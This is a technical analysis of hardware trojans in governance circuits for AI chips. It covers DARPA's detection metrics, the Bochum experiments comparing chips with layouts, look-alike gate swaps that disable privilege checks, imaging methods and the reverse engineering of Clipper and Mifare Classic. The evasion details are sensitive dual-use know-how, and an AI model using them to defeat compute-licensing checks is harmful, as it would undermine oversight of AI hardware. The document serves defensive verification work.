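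Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, made a trojan by swapping standard cells without adding any. The swapped cells look alike in electron-microscope images but give opposite outputs. Three swaps in a 65 nm layout, or two at 28 nm, made a processor's privilege check always pass, with no change to the wiring. The researchers tested this on layouts and did not manufacture the chips. The same change to a licence check would make it accept every licence, so a tester could expose it with one invalid licence. Hiding it from that test would require a trigger and many more swaps. The chipmaker can also avoid using the look-alike cells, which increased the area of the 28 nm design by 0.013 per cent.

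### How DARPA scored detection

DARPA began its TRUST program in 2007 to find changes of this kind in chips made under untrusted conditions. *Trust in Integrated Circuits* (Collins, 2008) describes three tasks: checking a custom chip's design, checking a chip from an untrusted foundry, and checking field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose logic the customer configures after manufacture. Companies developed the detection tools, and other organizations evaluated them. The University of Southern California supplied test chips, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory led a team playing the attacker, and Johns Hopkins University designed the scoring.

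The scoring assumed that an adversary already had access to the design and the factory, and it tested whether a tool could find the adversary's changes. In *Metrics for TRUST in Integrated Circuits*, Wilt, Meitzler and DeVale (2008) measured this with two probabilities. The probability of detection is the chance that the tool flags an altered transistor or wire, and the probability of false alarm is the chance that it flags an unaltered one. Both are necessary because a tool that flagged every transistor would catch every trojan without showing which transistors had been altered.

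DARPA's *TRUST* explains that the program looked for any change to the chip, malicious or not, so an inspector could report an extra gate without knowing its purpose. The tools still had to ignore harmless changes, such as the metal shapes foundries routinely add to make polishing more even. Wilt and colleagues also ruled out relying on a foundry's past record, since an adversary could leave many designs alone and alter only one that was worth the risk. The same objection applies to Trusted Foundry accreditation.

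In the first of three one-year phases, a tool for checking chips from an untrusted foundry had to detect 90 per cent of altered transistors and wrongly flag no more than 0.1 per cent of the others. The time limit for a chip of 100,000 transistors was 480 hours, counting both human and machine time. The targets for FPGA designs were the same, and for custom designs the detection target was 80 per cent. Each later phase required tools to check more transistors in less time, with a higher detection rate and fewer false alarms.

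The test chips needed enough altered transistors to make a score meaningful. If a tool finds all *M* of them, the lower limit on its true detection rate, at 90 per cent confidence, is 0.1<sup>1/(*M*+1)</sup>. The limit reaches 90 per cent when *M* is 21. If there were only five altered transistors, finding all of them would show only that the tool's true rate was probably above 68 per cent.

Petrie's block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, which makes it smaller than the first-phase target. A tool that just met the false-alarm limit would wrongly flag about 40 of them. The 64-bit comparator would still stand out because it would produce hundreds of flags close together. An A2-style trojan might add only a handful, so an analyst would have to examine every flagged spot to find it, which is manageable for one block. At 480 hours per chip, inspecting the 300-chip sample for a jointly inspected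 foundry would take over 16 years of laboratory time, compared with up to 150 years at the pace Collins described earlier.

The evidence on whether the tools met these targets is indirect. Collins called the goals "extremely challenging" in 2008. Defense Industry Daily's *Secure Semiconductors* lists an $11.9 million contract for Raytheon in the first phase and $10.7 million in each of the next two. Since the phases had go/no-go targets, the renewals suggest Raytheon did well enough to continue, but the contract notices give no detection rates.

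The successor program, Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits (IRIS), started with a call for proposals in September 2010. It aimed to work out what a chip does from the chip itself, decide whether anyone had maliciously modified it, and estimate how long it would last. This is harder than comparing a chip with a trusted design. The University of Southern California again supplied test chips, under contracts running to 2014. IRIS-style methods would matter most if the chipmaker refused to give an inspector the layout file. A regulator that could demand the layout of the governance block would only need the simpler comparison.

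Even with the layout, the inspector has to know that the design is free of trojans. Collins thought this might be the hardest of the three tasks, because design software checks that a chip does everything the specification requires but generally doesn't check for extra functions. The FPGA work is also relevant to some analog systems. The differential-equation solver's analog array, for example, comes with a digital board built around an FPGA, so an inspector would have to check the board's configuration as well as its silicon.

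### When normal behaviour is a range

An analog chip's output is never exact, unlike a digital circuit's, which is either right or wrong. Two unaltered crossbars with the same weights give slightly different currents because their cells, converters and temperatures differ. A tester therefore has to accept any result within a range, and a foundry could hide a change small enough to keep the output within that range.

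Testing many chips helps only to a limited extent. If individual chips vary by a typical amount σ, the average of *n* chips is uncertain by about σ/√*n*, so it takes 400 chips for a shift of one-tenth of σ to reach twice the uncertainty. The tester also has to know what the average should be, and can't learn this from chips made with the altered masks because they would all share the shift. Becker and colleagues note that circuit simulations are often too inaccurate to replace a chip known to be clean.

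Most governance circuitry would avoid this problem, because the licence check, signature engine and key storage would be digital even on an analog chip. The vulnerable point is where a digital decision controls an analog signal. Suppose the block is meant to cut off the readout when the licence expires, but the foundry has weakened the switch so that a third of the signal still gets through. Averaging repeated runs reduces random noise by the square root of the number of runs, so an owner could regain the original accuracy by running each calculation nine times. If only a hundredth got through, the owner would need 10,000 runs, which would make the chip practically useless. A tester should therefore measure how much signal remains when the switch is off, because an owner may still be able to recover the correct answers from output that looks wrong.

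A trojan is also easier to hide in an analog chip, because a capacitor like A2's is unusual among logic gates but common in data converters. Flash and resistive memory cells are hard to check because a layout doesn't show the values stored in them. Even if an image of the chip matches the layout, someone at the factory could have written in a value to help the owner. ACCEL's etched glass could not hold a trigger of the kinds described above, so an inspector could concentrate on the electronic die. Neuromorphic chips such as Akida and Loihi 2 are digital, so the ordinary methods apply to them.

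### How likely a foundry is to try

Becker and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan in practice. A year later, Dubrova and colleagues mentioned suspicions about hidden circuits in some PCs and processors but said that no one had confirmed them. Publicly confirmed cases of a foundry inserting a trojan still appear to be rare or non-existent. This is only moderately reassuring, because few buyers take chips apart to look for trojans.

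A commercial foundry that altered one customer's chip would risk losing all its customers, and the evidence would be in every chip made from the same masks. It would also have to tell the chip owners who were meant to benefit, and any of them might reveal the secret. Someone who only wants unlicensed computing power could more easily smuggle chips through a shell company or persuade a chipmaker to leave out the governance circuit. For ordinary export licensing, a trojan from the foundry is therefore probably one of the smaller risks. Cheap precautions in the design, such as guard wires and a keyed self-test, seem proportionate when combined with laboratory examination of a few chips.

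Under a treaty between rivals, by contrast, a state might control the foundry, own the data centres and want to appear compliant while breaking the limits. It would need to trust few outsiders with the secret and would have no customers to lose. The other side would then have good reason to insist on examining the silicon itself, even without a confirmed case of foundry tampering.

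## Comparing chips with their drawings: the Bochum experiments at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm

The best public evidence on whether such an examination works comes from Bochum in Germany. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues studied how efficiently an inspector could find trojans in four real chips with progressively smaller features. They assumed that the design was clean and that the attacker was someone at the foundry or someone handling the files or wafers on the way.

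### Forty changes to four drawings

Moos had designed the chips during his doctorate, so the team had both the finished silicon and the layout files. Because nobody could add a trojan to a finished chip, a "red team" altered the layout files instead, making ten changes per chip at random positions. In four places the altered layout showed a filler cell, a dummy that occupies a gap, where the chip had a working gate. In the other six it showed a different gate from the one on the chip. To an inspector, these mismatches look the same as if the foundry had changed the silicon. A "blue team" then searched for the changes without knowing what or where they were, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*.

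The blue team worked from the back of each chip because the transistors lie beneath the metal wiring. It milled the chip open, etched away the silicon with choline hydroxide and took several thousand pictures with a scanning electron microscope. Software stitched the pictures together, then flipped the image and corrected a slight distortion from the stitching to line it up with the layout file. The software could then cut out a picture of every cell and check it against its label.

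To find added gates, the software looked for vias in places where the drawing showed only filler. Vias are small metal plugs that connect one layer to the next and appear as bright dots in the pictures. To find replaced gates, the software compared each cell with a reference picture of another cell with the same label. Where that was not enough, it compared only the pattern of vias.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
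|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, including filler | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Added gates found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced gates found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Computing time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were replaced gates on the 28 nm chip. It also raised about 500 false alarms, which the university compares with a total of more than 1.5 million standard cells. That total is smaller than the table's 3.4 million, probably because it excludes filler cells. Dust or debris affected 161 cells. At 28 nm, a single speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells.

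By DARPA's scoring formula, finding all 30 changes at the three older nodes implies, at 90 per cent confidence, a true detection rate above about 93 per cent. But that figure applies to changes made at random, and a real attacker would choose the gates that are hardest to tell apart.

The microscope is the main expense. Flashbots put the price of a precise one at hundreds of thousands of dollars, although an inspector could rent time on one. If a laboratory charged $100 an hour, imaging one of the Bochum chips would cost between $2,300 and $5,300, not including preparation and staff. The analysis is cheap by comparison. In *Unlocking Hardware Security*, a talk about the experiment, Walendy, e7p and Becker say that ordinary computers are enough for it, and the team has published its pictures and code.

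These times are encouraging for governance circuitry on mature nodes. The 90 nm chip took about 16 hours of imaging per square millimetre. One of Petrie's licensing blocks would cover about a tenth of a square millimetre at 180 nm, so imaging it at that rate would take under two hours. ACCEL's whole electronic die would take about three days. Both estimates are probably too high, because features at 180 nm are larger and need less magnification. At the overall false-alarm rate for 28 nm, a block of 10,000 cells would produce two or three false alarms, which an analyst could check by eye.

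But the method examines only the layer that contains the gates. A foundry could leave every gate in place and change the wiring above, for example by connecting the output of the licence check to a permanent "yes". To rule that out, the inspector would also have to strip and photograph the metal layers one by one, and the inspection would take several times as long.

### Gates that look the same from behind

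The three misses at 28 nm could have happened because the pictures were too poor, which a better microscope would fix, or because the gates themselves looked too similar, in which case a better microscope might not help. Dorschel and colleagues went back to the published pictures to find out which.

To remove as much noise as they could, they lined up 50 copies of each type of gate from the same chip and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. This removed random specks and left a clean map of where the vias belonged. They then compared the maps of every pair of gates with the same width but different functions, since a gate of another width would not fit into the same gap.

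Their similarity score is the share of vias in two gates that match. Two vias match if they are closer together than half the chip's minimum feature spacing. If one gate has *a* vias, the other has *b*, and *m* pairs match, the score is 2*m*/(*a* + *b*). The score is 1 if the two patterns are identical and 0 if no vias match. In one of their examples, two OR gates have 16 vias in total and 12 of them match, which gives a score of 0.75.

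| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity of different gates | 0.35 | 0.373 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Pairs with identical via patterns | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Replaced gates found on retest | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| False alarms on retest | 30 | over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

The averages barely differ from 90 to 40 nm, then rise sharply at 28 nm. The few most similar pairs matter more to an attacker than the average does. Most of these pairs have opposite functions, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which reverses it. In the identical pair at 40 nm, one cell supplies a constant 1 and the other a constant 0. Swapping them could flip a fixed setting, such as one that keeps a test port closed.

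Dorschel and colleagues used the same images and found all three changes that the first team had missed, so the first team could have caught them with better software. But at 65 nm, their method mistook bright flaws in the images for vias and raised more than 5,000 false alarms, compared with six for the older method. They suggest using the two methods together, since each fails for different reasons.

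Software that looks only at the vias cannot distinguish gates with identical via patterns, even in sharper images. The remaining options are to examine the doping, which would be expensive across a whole chip, or to test the circuit's behaviour. Stripping the chip from the front would reveal differences between some similar gates, but little or none between those whose contacts are in the same places.

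The researchers used such look-alikes for their backdoor in Ibex, a small open-source processor core, with three swaps at 65 nm and two at 28 nm. The Bochum dataset already contained pictures of nearly all the gates involved, so they could work out what a microscope would show without making a chip, and the backdoor exists only in layouts and simulation.

Avoiding the look-alike gates at 28 nm meant barring nine types, each in eight variants. This made the circuit 0.047 per cent slower and increased its power use by 0.022 per cent and its area by a negligible amount. A foundry could still insert a barred gate from its library, but the gate would no longer resemble the one it replaced, so an inspector could find it. The designer can also calculate the scores from the foundry's design kit, if it shows the vias, without buying a microscope or making a test chip. A regulator could reasonably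 demand this for any governance block.

The case for mature nodes is good but incomplete. Dorschel and colleagues studied only one library at each node, so some of the jump at 28 nm may be due to that particular library. They suspect that tighter packing makes gates more regular and that the trend will continue at newer nodes. Their data don't cover 180 nm, the node used for ACCEL's electronics, and the identical pair at 90 nm shows that large features don't guarantee distinct gates. The 28 nm result is more worrying for BrainChip's Akida and the electronics in Lightelligence's PACE, which are both made at that node.

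### How many chips to take apart

Electron microscopy destroys the chip, so the inspector learns about a sample and has to infer the rest. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the chips carry a change, and that an inspector picks *n* at random and always recognises the change. The chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of catching at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

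If 1 per cent of the chips are altered, the inspector needs a random sample of 299 for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip. The number falls to 29 if 10 per cent are altered and rises to 2,995 if 0.1 per cent are. The sample size *n* is about 3/*f*, where *f* is the fraction of chips altered.

If a foundry alters its only mask set, every chip carries the change (*f* = 1), so examining a single chip can reveal it. This is also the foundry's cheapest attack, and therefore the most likely one. Examining three or four chips, to guard against dust and mistakes, would be enough to check for it.

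A second mask set used on only some of the chips can be looked for by imaging a sample. At the 90 nm imaging rate, photographing the gates of one licensing block on each of 299 chips would take about three weeks of microscope time, excluding preparation and the wiring. That is far less than the 16 years implied by DARPA's first-phase time limit. A foundry could evade the sample by altering fewer chips, but it would then gain less. For a state that wanted a tenth of its AI chips to run without licences, the relevant sample would be 29 chips.

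The formula also assumes that the inspector never overlooks a change. If each altered chip has an even chance of being recognised, roughly the rate for replaced gates in the first 28 nm test, the sample for *f* = 1 per cent doubles to 598. A larger sample helps only if the misses are random, as when dust covers a gate on one chip but not on the next. If the foundry has swapped two gates that look identical, the inspector will miss the change on every chip, so barring look-alike gates is far more useful than buying hundreds of extra chips.

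Destructive inspection is also harder to justify for small production runs. If ten chips in a batch of 1,000 had been altered, an inspector would have to destroy 258 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Few makers of a specialised photonic processor would accept losing a quarter of their output, and controlling the masks and wafers would be cheaper for such a chip.

The results also have to convince people who were not in the laboratory. Flashbots point out that a picture of a destroyed chip is hard to match to the chip it came from, so a dishonest inspector could frame a manufacturer. They suggest assigning chips at random to inspectors and buyers, which stops a foundry from sending altered chips to chosen customers. Between rival states, an accusation about a shared mask is easy to settle because the other side can take apart another chip and look in the same place. This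 is harder with one rare chip, which no one can re-examine after it has been destroyed.

### Looking through the back with infrared light

An inspection method that left chips intact could be used on the chips a data centre runs. Huang (2023) proposed doing this with infrared light. Silicon blocks visible light but becomes transparent at wavelengths of about 1,000 nm. A slightly modified ordinary digital camera can therefore photograph the first layer of metal through the back of a chip lit at about 1,050 nm.

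The same wavelength limits the detail. A conventional microscope in air cannot separate features much closer together than half the wavelength of the light, which here is about 500 nm, and Huang's images resolve roughly a micrometre. Node size therefore matters a great deal. In bunniestudios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, on his own website, Huang judges that the method has a reasonable chance of counting every gate on a 130 nm chip. At 22 nm, where a gate may cover only a few pixels, it can still rule out more than a couple of dozen extra flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. (The method has no connection with DARPA's program of the same name.)

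At 180 nm, an infrared image should easily show the 64-bit comparator that a foundry might add to a licence check. Infrared imaging cannot trace the upper wiring or identify a swapped gate of the same size, and Flashbots expect doping changes to be among the hardest to detect with it.

Huang addresses this by combining the pictures with an electrical test called a scan chain. Most chips already contain one, which links the registers into a long string so that a tester can load a pattern of bits, let the gates process it and read the result. A trojan could detect the test and give correct results until it ends, but it would need extra gates to do so, and the infrared picture limits how many could be hidden. A simple scan might be enough at 130 nm, but a 22 nm chip would need a more elaborate one that a trojan would need more gates to evade.

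bunniestudios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026) examines how much could be hidden in the memory of the Baochip-1x, a 22 nm chip that Huang helped to design. Without inspection, a designer could hide several kilobytes of memory that respond only to a secret sequence. Infrared pictures rule that out, because even the smallest memory block has visible supporting circuits. Someone with enough control at the factory might still add an extra row, which could hold a copy of a secret key. Huang considers detecting such a row a coin toss overall, likely at 22 nm and certain on an older node.

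The method's great advantage is speed. Huang's automated machine photographs a whole chip in minutes. At five minutes each, it could scan 1,000 chips in about three and a half days. An inspector could take a few chips apart, confirm under an electron microscope that they match the layout, and then use infrared to compare all the others with them. This would reveal a second mask set that added a block of logic, even if the foundry used it for only ten chips. It would not reveal a second set that swapped two gates, so the sampling problem would remain for the smallest trojans.

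Infrared inspection also conflicts with protecting the chip from its owner. It needs an exposed back, preferably polished to a mirror finish, whereas secure chips often have a protective mesh or epoxy layer. The user of a personal device can inspect the chip and then cover it. The owner of a governance chip may want to attack it, so someone else would have to cover the chip after inspection and before delivery, and both sides would have to trust that step. The scan chain has a similar drawback because it can be used to read out a chip's secrets. Huang suggests letting the user run the test once and then disable it permanently.

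### X-rays and the third dimension

X-rays can show the wiring as well as the gates, in three dimensions and at much finer resolution. The best results come from synchrotrons, particle accelerators that fill a building. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (2022) cites earlier work by Holler and colleagues that imaged a 22 nm chip at a resolution of 14.6 nm. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that a Swiss team reached 4 nm with 40 hours of data collection. A stronger X-ray source could in theory reduce that to one hour.

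Resolution is only part of the problem. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) used 2,000 scans to produce a detailed picture of part of a 16 nm chip, and the boundaries between layers were still ambiguous because the X-rays passed through at an angle. The parties to a treaty could book time at a synchrotron to settle a serious dispute, but could hardly do so for routine checks.

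Laboratory machines are improving. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes one at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that produced a three-dimensional image of part of a 130 nm chip. It resolved details of 75 to 80 nm, enough to see wires 160 nm wide. The scan covered about 1,200 cubic micrometres in just over ten hours, while the previous detector took about 240 hours to scan the same region. The researchers estimate that a scan of under two hours would have produced a similar image.

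The circuitry in the sample was 3.3 micrometres thick, so that volume covers only about 360 square micrometres of chip. A licensing block at 180 nm would need around 280 such scans, which would take nearly four months at the speed achieved and about three weeks at the faster one. The researchers also had to thin the chip until only six layers of circuitry remained, so it could not have gone back into service. Commercial X-ray machines leave the chip intact, but their resolution of 300 nm to 1 micrometre is too coarse to follow the finest wires even at 180 nm.

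For now, laboratory X-rays are most useful on small areas that other methods have flagged. An inspector who doubted one connection in a licence check could scan that spot and follow the wires up through the chip without stripping away each layer in turn.

### Hand-drawn analog and photonic layouts

The Bochum method depends on standard cells. Each gate comes from a library of a few hundred types, carries a label in the layout file and usually appears many times on the chip. Governance circuitry would mostly be built from standard cells even on an analog accelerator, so the results should apply to the licence check and the signature engine. A small block might contain too few copies of some gates to average out the noise. The inspector would then have to derive the reference patterns from the design kit or examine those gates by eye.

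Engineers often draw the amplifiers and converters in the rest of an analog chip by hand, choosing the size of each transistor separately. There is no library of gates to compare these circuits against, so the inspector has to check the outline of every shape against the layout. Earlier researchers compared whole chips with layouts in this way, without identifying individual cells. Dorschel and colleagues note that comparing outlines in the metal layer is a harder computing problem than comparing dots, and that researchers are still working on it.

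A more basic difficulty is that an analog chip's dimensions vary, just as its output does. A transistor can be 3 per cent too wide because the foundry weakened the circuit or because the process varied that day. Electron microscopes can measure the difference at 180 nm but can't show its cause. The inspector would need a tolerance for each dimension, based on how much a deviation would change the circuit's behaviour, and probably only the designer knows that.

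Repetition makes some analog parts easier to check. A crossbar contains thousands of nominally identical memory cells, and its converters often repeat along the edge. An inspector should be able to spot one that differs from the rest without the layout, but would still need it to detect a change made to all of them. According to bunniestudios, analog blocks are easy to count in infrared images but hard to test with scan chains, which leaves only the imaging half of Huang's combined method.

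Photonic chips present the opposite problem from digital ones. Their light channels, called waveguides, are large enough to find, and an added branch or detector should be visible. But a waveguide that is a nanometre too wide along its length can noticeably shift the phase of the light, and none of these methods measures width that precisely across a whole chip. Ordinary manufacturing errors cause similar shifts, which designers correct by calibrating the finished chip. An inspector would therefore learn more by measuring the light than by photographing the waveguide.

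A chipmaker can avoid most of this difficulty by choosing where the governance block acts. If the block controls the analog or photonic part through a few digital switches, the inspector can compare the block and the switches with the layout and check the switches for leftover signal. If it instead gradually alters a hand-drawn amplifier, the inspector has to judge whether the amplifier's dimensions are acceptable, and the Bochum results are little help with that.

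## Reading a secret circuit from silicon: the Clipper chip and Mifare Classic

An inspector with the layout file only has to check that the chip matches it, but an owner or a rival usually has no such file and must work out the design from the chip itself. A designer might therefore try to protect a governance circuit by keeping its design secret. Two chips from the 1990s relied on this kind of secrecy. The US government's Clipper chip failed even though no one had publicly reverse-engineered its circuit. The cipher in Mifare Classic, a cheap chip used in transport tickets and door passes, stayed secret for 14 years, until researchers recovered it using polishing materials and an ordinary light microscope.

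### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government announced an encryption chip for telephones that would let police with legal authority decrypt calls. Each Clipper chip held its own secret key, and two escrow agents each kept half of a copy of that key. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. Once both agents had released their halves, officials could use this field to recover the key for that call. Clipper is a close precedent for governance circuitry because it served an outside party from inside a commercial product someone else owned.

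The NSA specified the chip's functions, according to *CLIPPER CHIP TECHNOLOGY*, a technical summary from that month. Mykotronx designed the logic, and VLSI manufactured the chips, which cost $16 blank and $26 programmed. Mykotronx did the programming, writing a serial number, the chip's own key, a "family key" shared by all Clipper chips, and control software into each chip, so VLSI did not need to handle any keys. VLSI may not have had the complete cipher either, since *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) lists the classified cipher, Skipjack, among the items programmed into the chips at a secure facility. A governance scheme could also separate manufacture from programming to keep the keys away from the foundry, but the foundry could still alter the circuit.

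The technical summary claimed that Clipper could resist reverse engineering by "a very sophisticated, well funded adversary". Its secrets were in antifuses, tiny links between two metal layers that start to conduct when a high voltage melts a path through them. In *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of his 2020 textbook, Ross Anderson explains that an attacker can strip an antifuse chip layer by layer and see the links with a suitable chemical stain, although the maker of another such chip called its product "virtually impossible to reverse engineer". This destroys the chip, so it is of little use for stealing a key that no other chip has. But every Clipper chip had the same family key, so destroying one chip might have been enough to obtain it.

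Outsiders had little chance to test the claim. The government invited five experts to review Skipjack, and one of them, Walter Tuchman, also studied the protection against reverse engineering. Their July 1993 report covered only the cipher and left the rest for a later report. They had about five weeks and mainly reviewed the NSA's own design and testing, because a full evaluation would have taken years of work. Anderson tried repeatedly to get a sample chip and never succeeded. In 2009 Travis Goodspeed opened one and photographed the die. Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip* presents this as proof of how easy such work is. Recovering the cipher would take much more work than photographing the die, and there seems to be no published attempt to go further.

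Clipper failed for other reasons. In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone encryptor that used an ordinary cipher. *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, by the cryptographer Matt Blaze, explains that officials persuaded the company to switch to Clipper and promised to buy a significant number of units. No other product ever used the chip. The scheme was voluntary, and in a statement circulated by the digital-rights group EFF, the White House said it would not propose laws to limit other encryption. Opponents argued that criminals would avoid Clipper, and free programs such as PGP soon offered an alternative. In 1994 Blaze, then at AT&T, found a weakness in the protocol that let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. The project had ended by 1996, and the NSA published Skipjack in 1998.

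A governance circuit could fail in the same ways even if nobody ever read it. A voluntary scheme that covered only unconventional chips, such as analog or photonic accelerators, would give buyers a reason to choose conventional chips instead.

### Mifare Classic

Mifare Classic came from Philips, whose chip business later became NXP. The company had sold more than a billion of the chips by the time Nohl, Evans and colleagues described how they had recovered the cipher in *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag* (2008). They dissolved the plastic cards in acetone, which took about half an hour and left bare chips of roughly one square millimetre. They polished away one layer at a time and photographed all six layers through a light microscope at 500 times magnification. The slides for a later talk, *Secret Algorithms in Hardware* (Nohl, 2008), suggest polishing by hand "on your kitchen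 table". The chips tended to tilt, so one picture often showed parts of several layers. The team used free panorama software to piece the layers together.

The Mifare Classic chip had several thousand gates but only about 70 types of gate. After the researchers marked an example of each type, software found all the others in under ten minutes. They then located the cipher without tracing the whole circuit. Its key was 48 bits long, so they looked for a register of at least 48 bits surrounded by XOR gates, which compare two bits and are common in ciphers. They found both in one corner of the chip, along with a circuit that had an output but no input and was probably the random-number generator.

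The cryptographic part was equivalent to only about 400 simple gates, or under 10 per cent of the total, according to slides that Nohl, Starbug and Plötz (2007) presented at a hacker conference that December. The team traced its wires largely by hand. This was tedious and caused mistakes, which they caught with repeated checks and statistical tests. The images did not show the order in which the key and the card's number entered the cipher, so the researchers worked it out by experimenting with the messages between a card and a reader.

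Nohl and colleagues don't give the process node, the hours of work or the total cost. The node was probably coarser than 180 nm, because the design dated from the mid-1990s and a light microscope cannot separate features much less than a quarter of a micrometre apart. The chip had no camouflage or other defence against reverse engineering, so we can infer little from it about how long a determined designer could delay reverse engineering.

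Secrecy had mainly hidden the Mifare Classic's weak design. The key was short, the random numbers were predictable, and an attacker who had prepared in advance could find a card's key within minutes. London used the chip in its Oyster cards, and the Dutch government began to reconsider its plan for a national ticketing system, according to the UVA Security Research Group's *Mifare Cipher Exposed* (2008).

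A second group, at Radboud University in the Netherlands, recovered the cipher mainly by studying how cards and readers communicate. The university's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* reports that NXP asked a court to stop the group from publishing, but the judge refused in July 2008. The cipher might therefore have become public even if nobody had been able to photograph the chip.

### Effort at 180 nm, 28 nm and below

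Reverse engineering has a physical half and a functional half. In the physical half, the analyst removes the package, strips and photographs the layers, and uses software to join the pictures and identify the gates and wires, which produces a netlist. *CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) describes the functional half as exploratory work with no fixed order. The netlist has no labels, so the analyst groups the gates into modules, looks for registers and data paths, and compares the modules with a library of known functions.

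Reading an unknown circuit from a chip is harder than checking a chip against its layout file, as the Bochum team did. The analyst may first have to work out what each type of gate does, and has to follow the wiring through every metal layer. One misread wire can produce a circuit that makes no sense, whereas an inspector with the layout file would only have one more false alarm to check.

Smaller features mostly affect the physical half of the work. A light microscope is near its limit at 180 nm, so finer chips require an electron microscope and more precise ways to remove each thin layer without damaging the next. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026) reviews 187 papers and describes sample preparation and imaging equipment that costs millions of dollars. Most of the papers that name a process cover nodes from 180 nm to 28 nm. Only four deal with the finned transistors used at about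 22 nm and below, and none with the newest transistor design. Academics have therefore not shown that they can read chips made on the newest nodes, although commercial and government laboratories may have unpublished methods.

Dust, uneven etching and blurred images cause errors at every node, and Karadağ and colleagues say reading a chip perfectly requires several copies of it. In the 1990s, an early automated system needed about six copies and two weeks to reverse-engineer Intel's 80386 processor, which had features of about a micrometre. A buyer of mass-market accelerators could easily spare six chips, but the owner of a rare photonic processor might not be able to.

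The best published price for reading a circuit from silicon is for smartcard chips. *Tamper Resistance* reports that Chinese firms charged 30 cents a gate in 2020, or about $30,000 for a typical 100,000-gate smartcard. Most smartcard chips of that period used a process of about 90 nm. At this price, reading one of Petrie's licensing blocks, with roughly 10,000 gates, would cost about $3,000. Reading ACCEL's electronic die would cost at most about $140,000, even if digital gates filled all of it.

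The price is the same for every node, so it doesn't show how much more a firm would charge per gate at 28 nm. But even at a constant price per gate, newer chips would cost more to read because they hold far more gates in the same area. Bochum's 28 nm chip had nearly 1.5 million cells, including filler, in about one square millimetre. At 30 cents each, reading them would cost up to $440,000, compared with about $30,000 for a square millimetre of logic at 180 nm.

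Working out what a circuit does depends much more on the number of gates and how they connect than on their size. A licence check made at 28 nm has much the same netlist as one made at 180 nm, so using an older process makes a governance circuit cheaper to photograph but doesn't make the recovered netlist easier to understand.

Better software could reduce the labour in both halves, but the evidence for this is weak. Karadağ and colleagues doubt that software will ever read chip images entirely on its own, because models trained on one chip often fail on another and people still have to correct the results. They also criticise research on netlist analysis for assuming overly ideal conditions. They tested all 30 tools and datasets published with the papers and could reproduce the main results for only seven. These limits offer a designer little reassurance, because a governance block is small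 enough for patient people to analyse by hand.

### What an adversary could gain

An attacker's easiest goal is to find the governance block without understanding it. Hepp and colleagues describe an attack on an AES encryption circuit that needed two identical chips. The researchers photographed the gates of one chip and used software to find its flip-flops, then aimed a laser at the same places on the other chip, without having to recover the netlist. Knowing where to aim, and knowing something about the cipher and its timing, made the attack several hundred times faster.

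Secrecy can only delay this search. Anderson notes that blocks are clearly visible on older chips, while design software now tends to scatter gates so thoroughly that only the memories stand out. A designer could scatter the gates of a governance block at 180 nm too. On an analog or photonic accelerator, however, the governance block might be one of the few areas of dense digital logic, and a signature check has large arithmetic circuits that an analyst could recognise. If the chip held thousands of identical blocks, as Petrie proposes, an analyst could find them by adapting the software that found repeated gates in Mifare Classic. Publishing the design would make the first block easier to recognise, but it would also help honest inspectors.

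An attacker gains much less by learning the algorithm of a sound design, such as Petrie's licence check, which contains no secret key. The attacker still learns where disturbing the circuit might be useful and can look for mistakes in the design. Flashbots accept that obscurity slows attacks.

Hepp and colleagues interviewed 21 specialists, including themselves, who weighted five factors that affect how easy an attack is. The availability of design information got the lowest weight, 0.35, while the other four got between 0.69 and 0.75. These weights are only the opinions of a small group of experts, but they fit the history of Mifare Classic. Secrecy delayed attacks on the chip, but it also kept outside experts from finding the flaws before a billion chips were in use. For a governance circuit that rival states have to trust, early outside review is probably more valuable than that delay.

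The netlist shows where the chip stores its key and which circuits use it, but usually not the key itself. The key is data and must stay secret however good the design is. The specialists also ranked the loss of secrets held on a chip as the most serious of five kinds of harm, and the loss of design secrets as the least serious.

A key shared by every chip, like Clipper's family key, is the riskiest kind. Even if each chip has its own key, the key's safety depends on the chip's resistance to physical attacks, and hiding the surrounding circuit adds little.

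An adversary might instead want to copy the accelerator and leave out the governance block. The government kept Skipjack secret partly to prevent a similar move with telephones. Brickell and colleagues explain that anyone who knew the cipher could have built a device that worked with Clipper telephones but didn't give police proper access. Without the cipher, a rival's telephone could not have exchanged encrypted calls with Clipper telephones.

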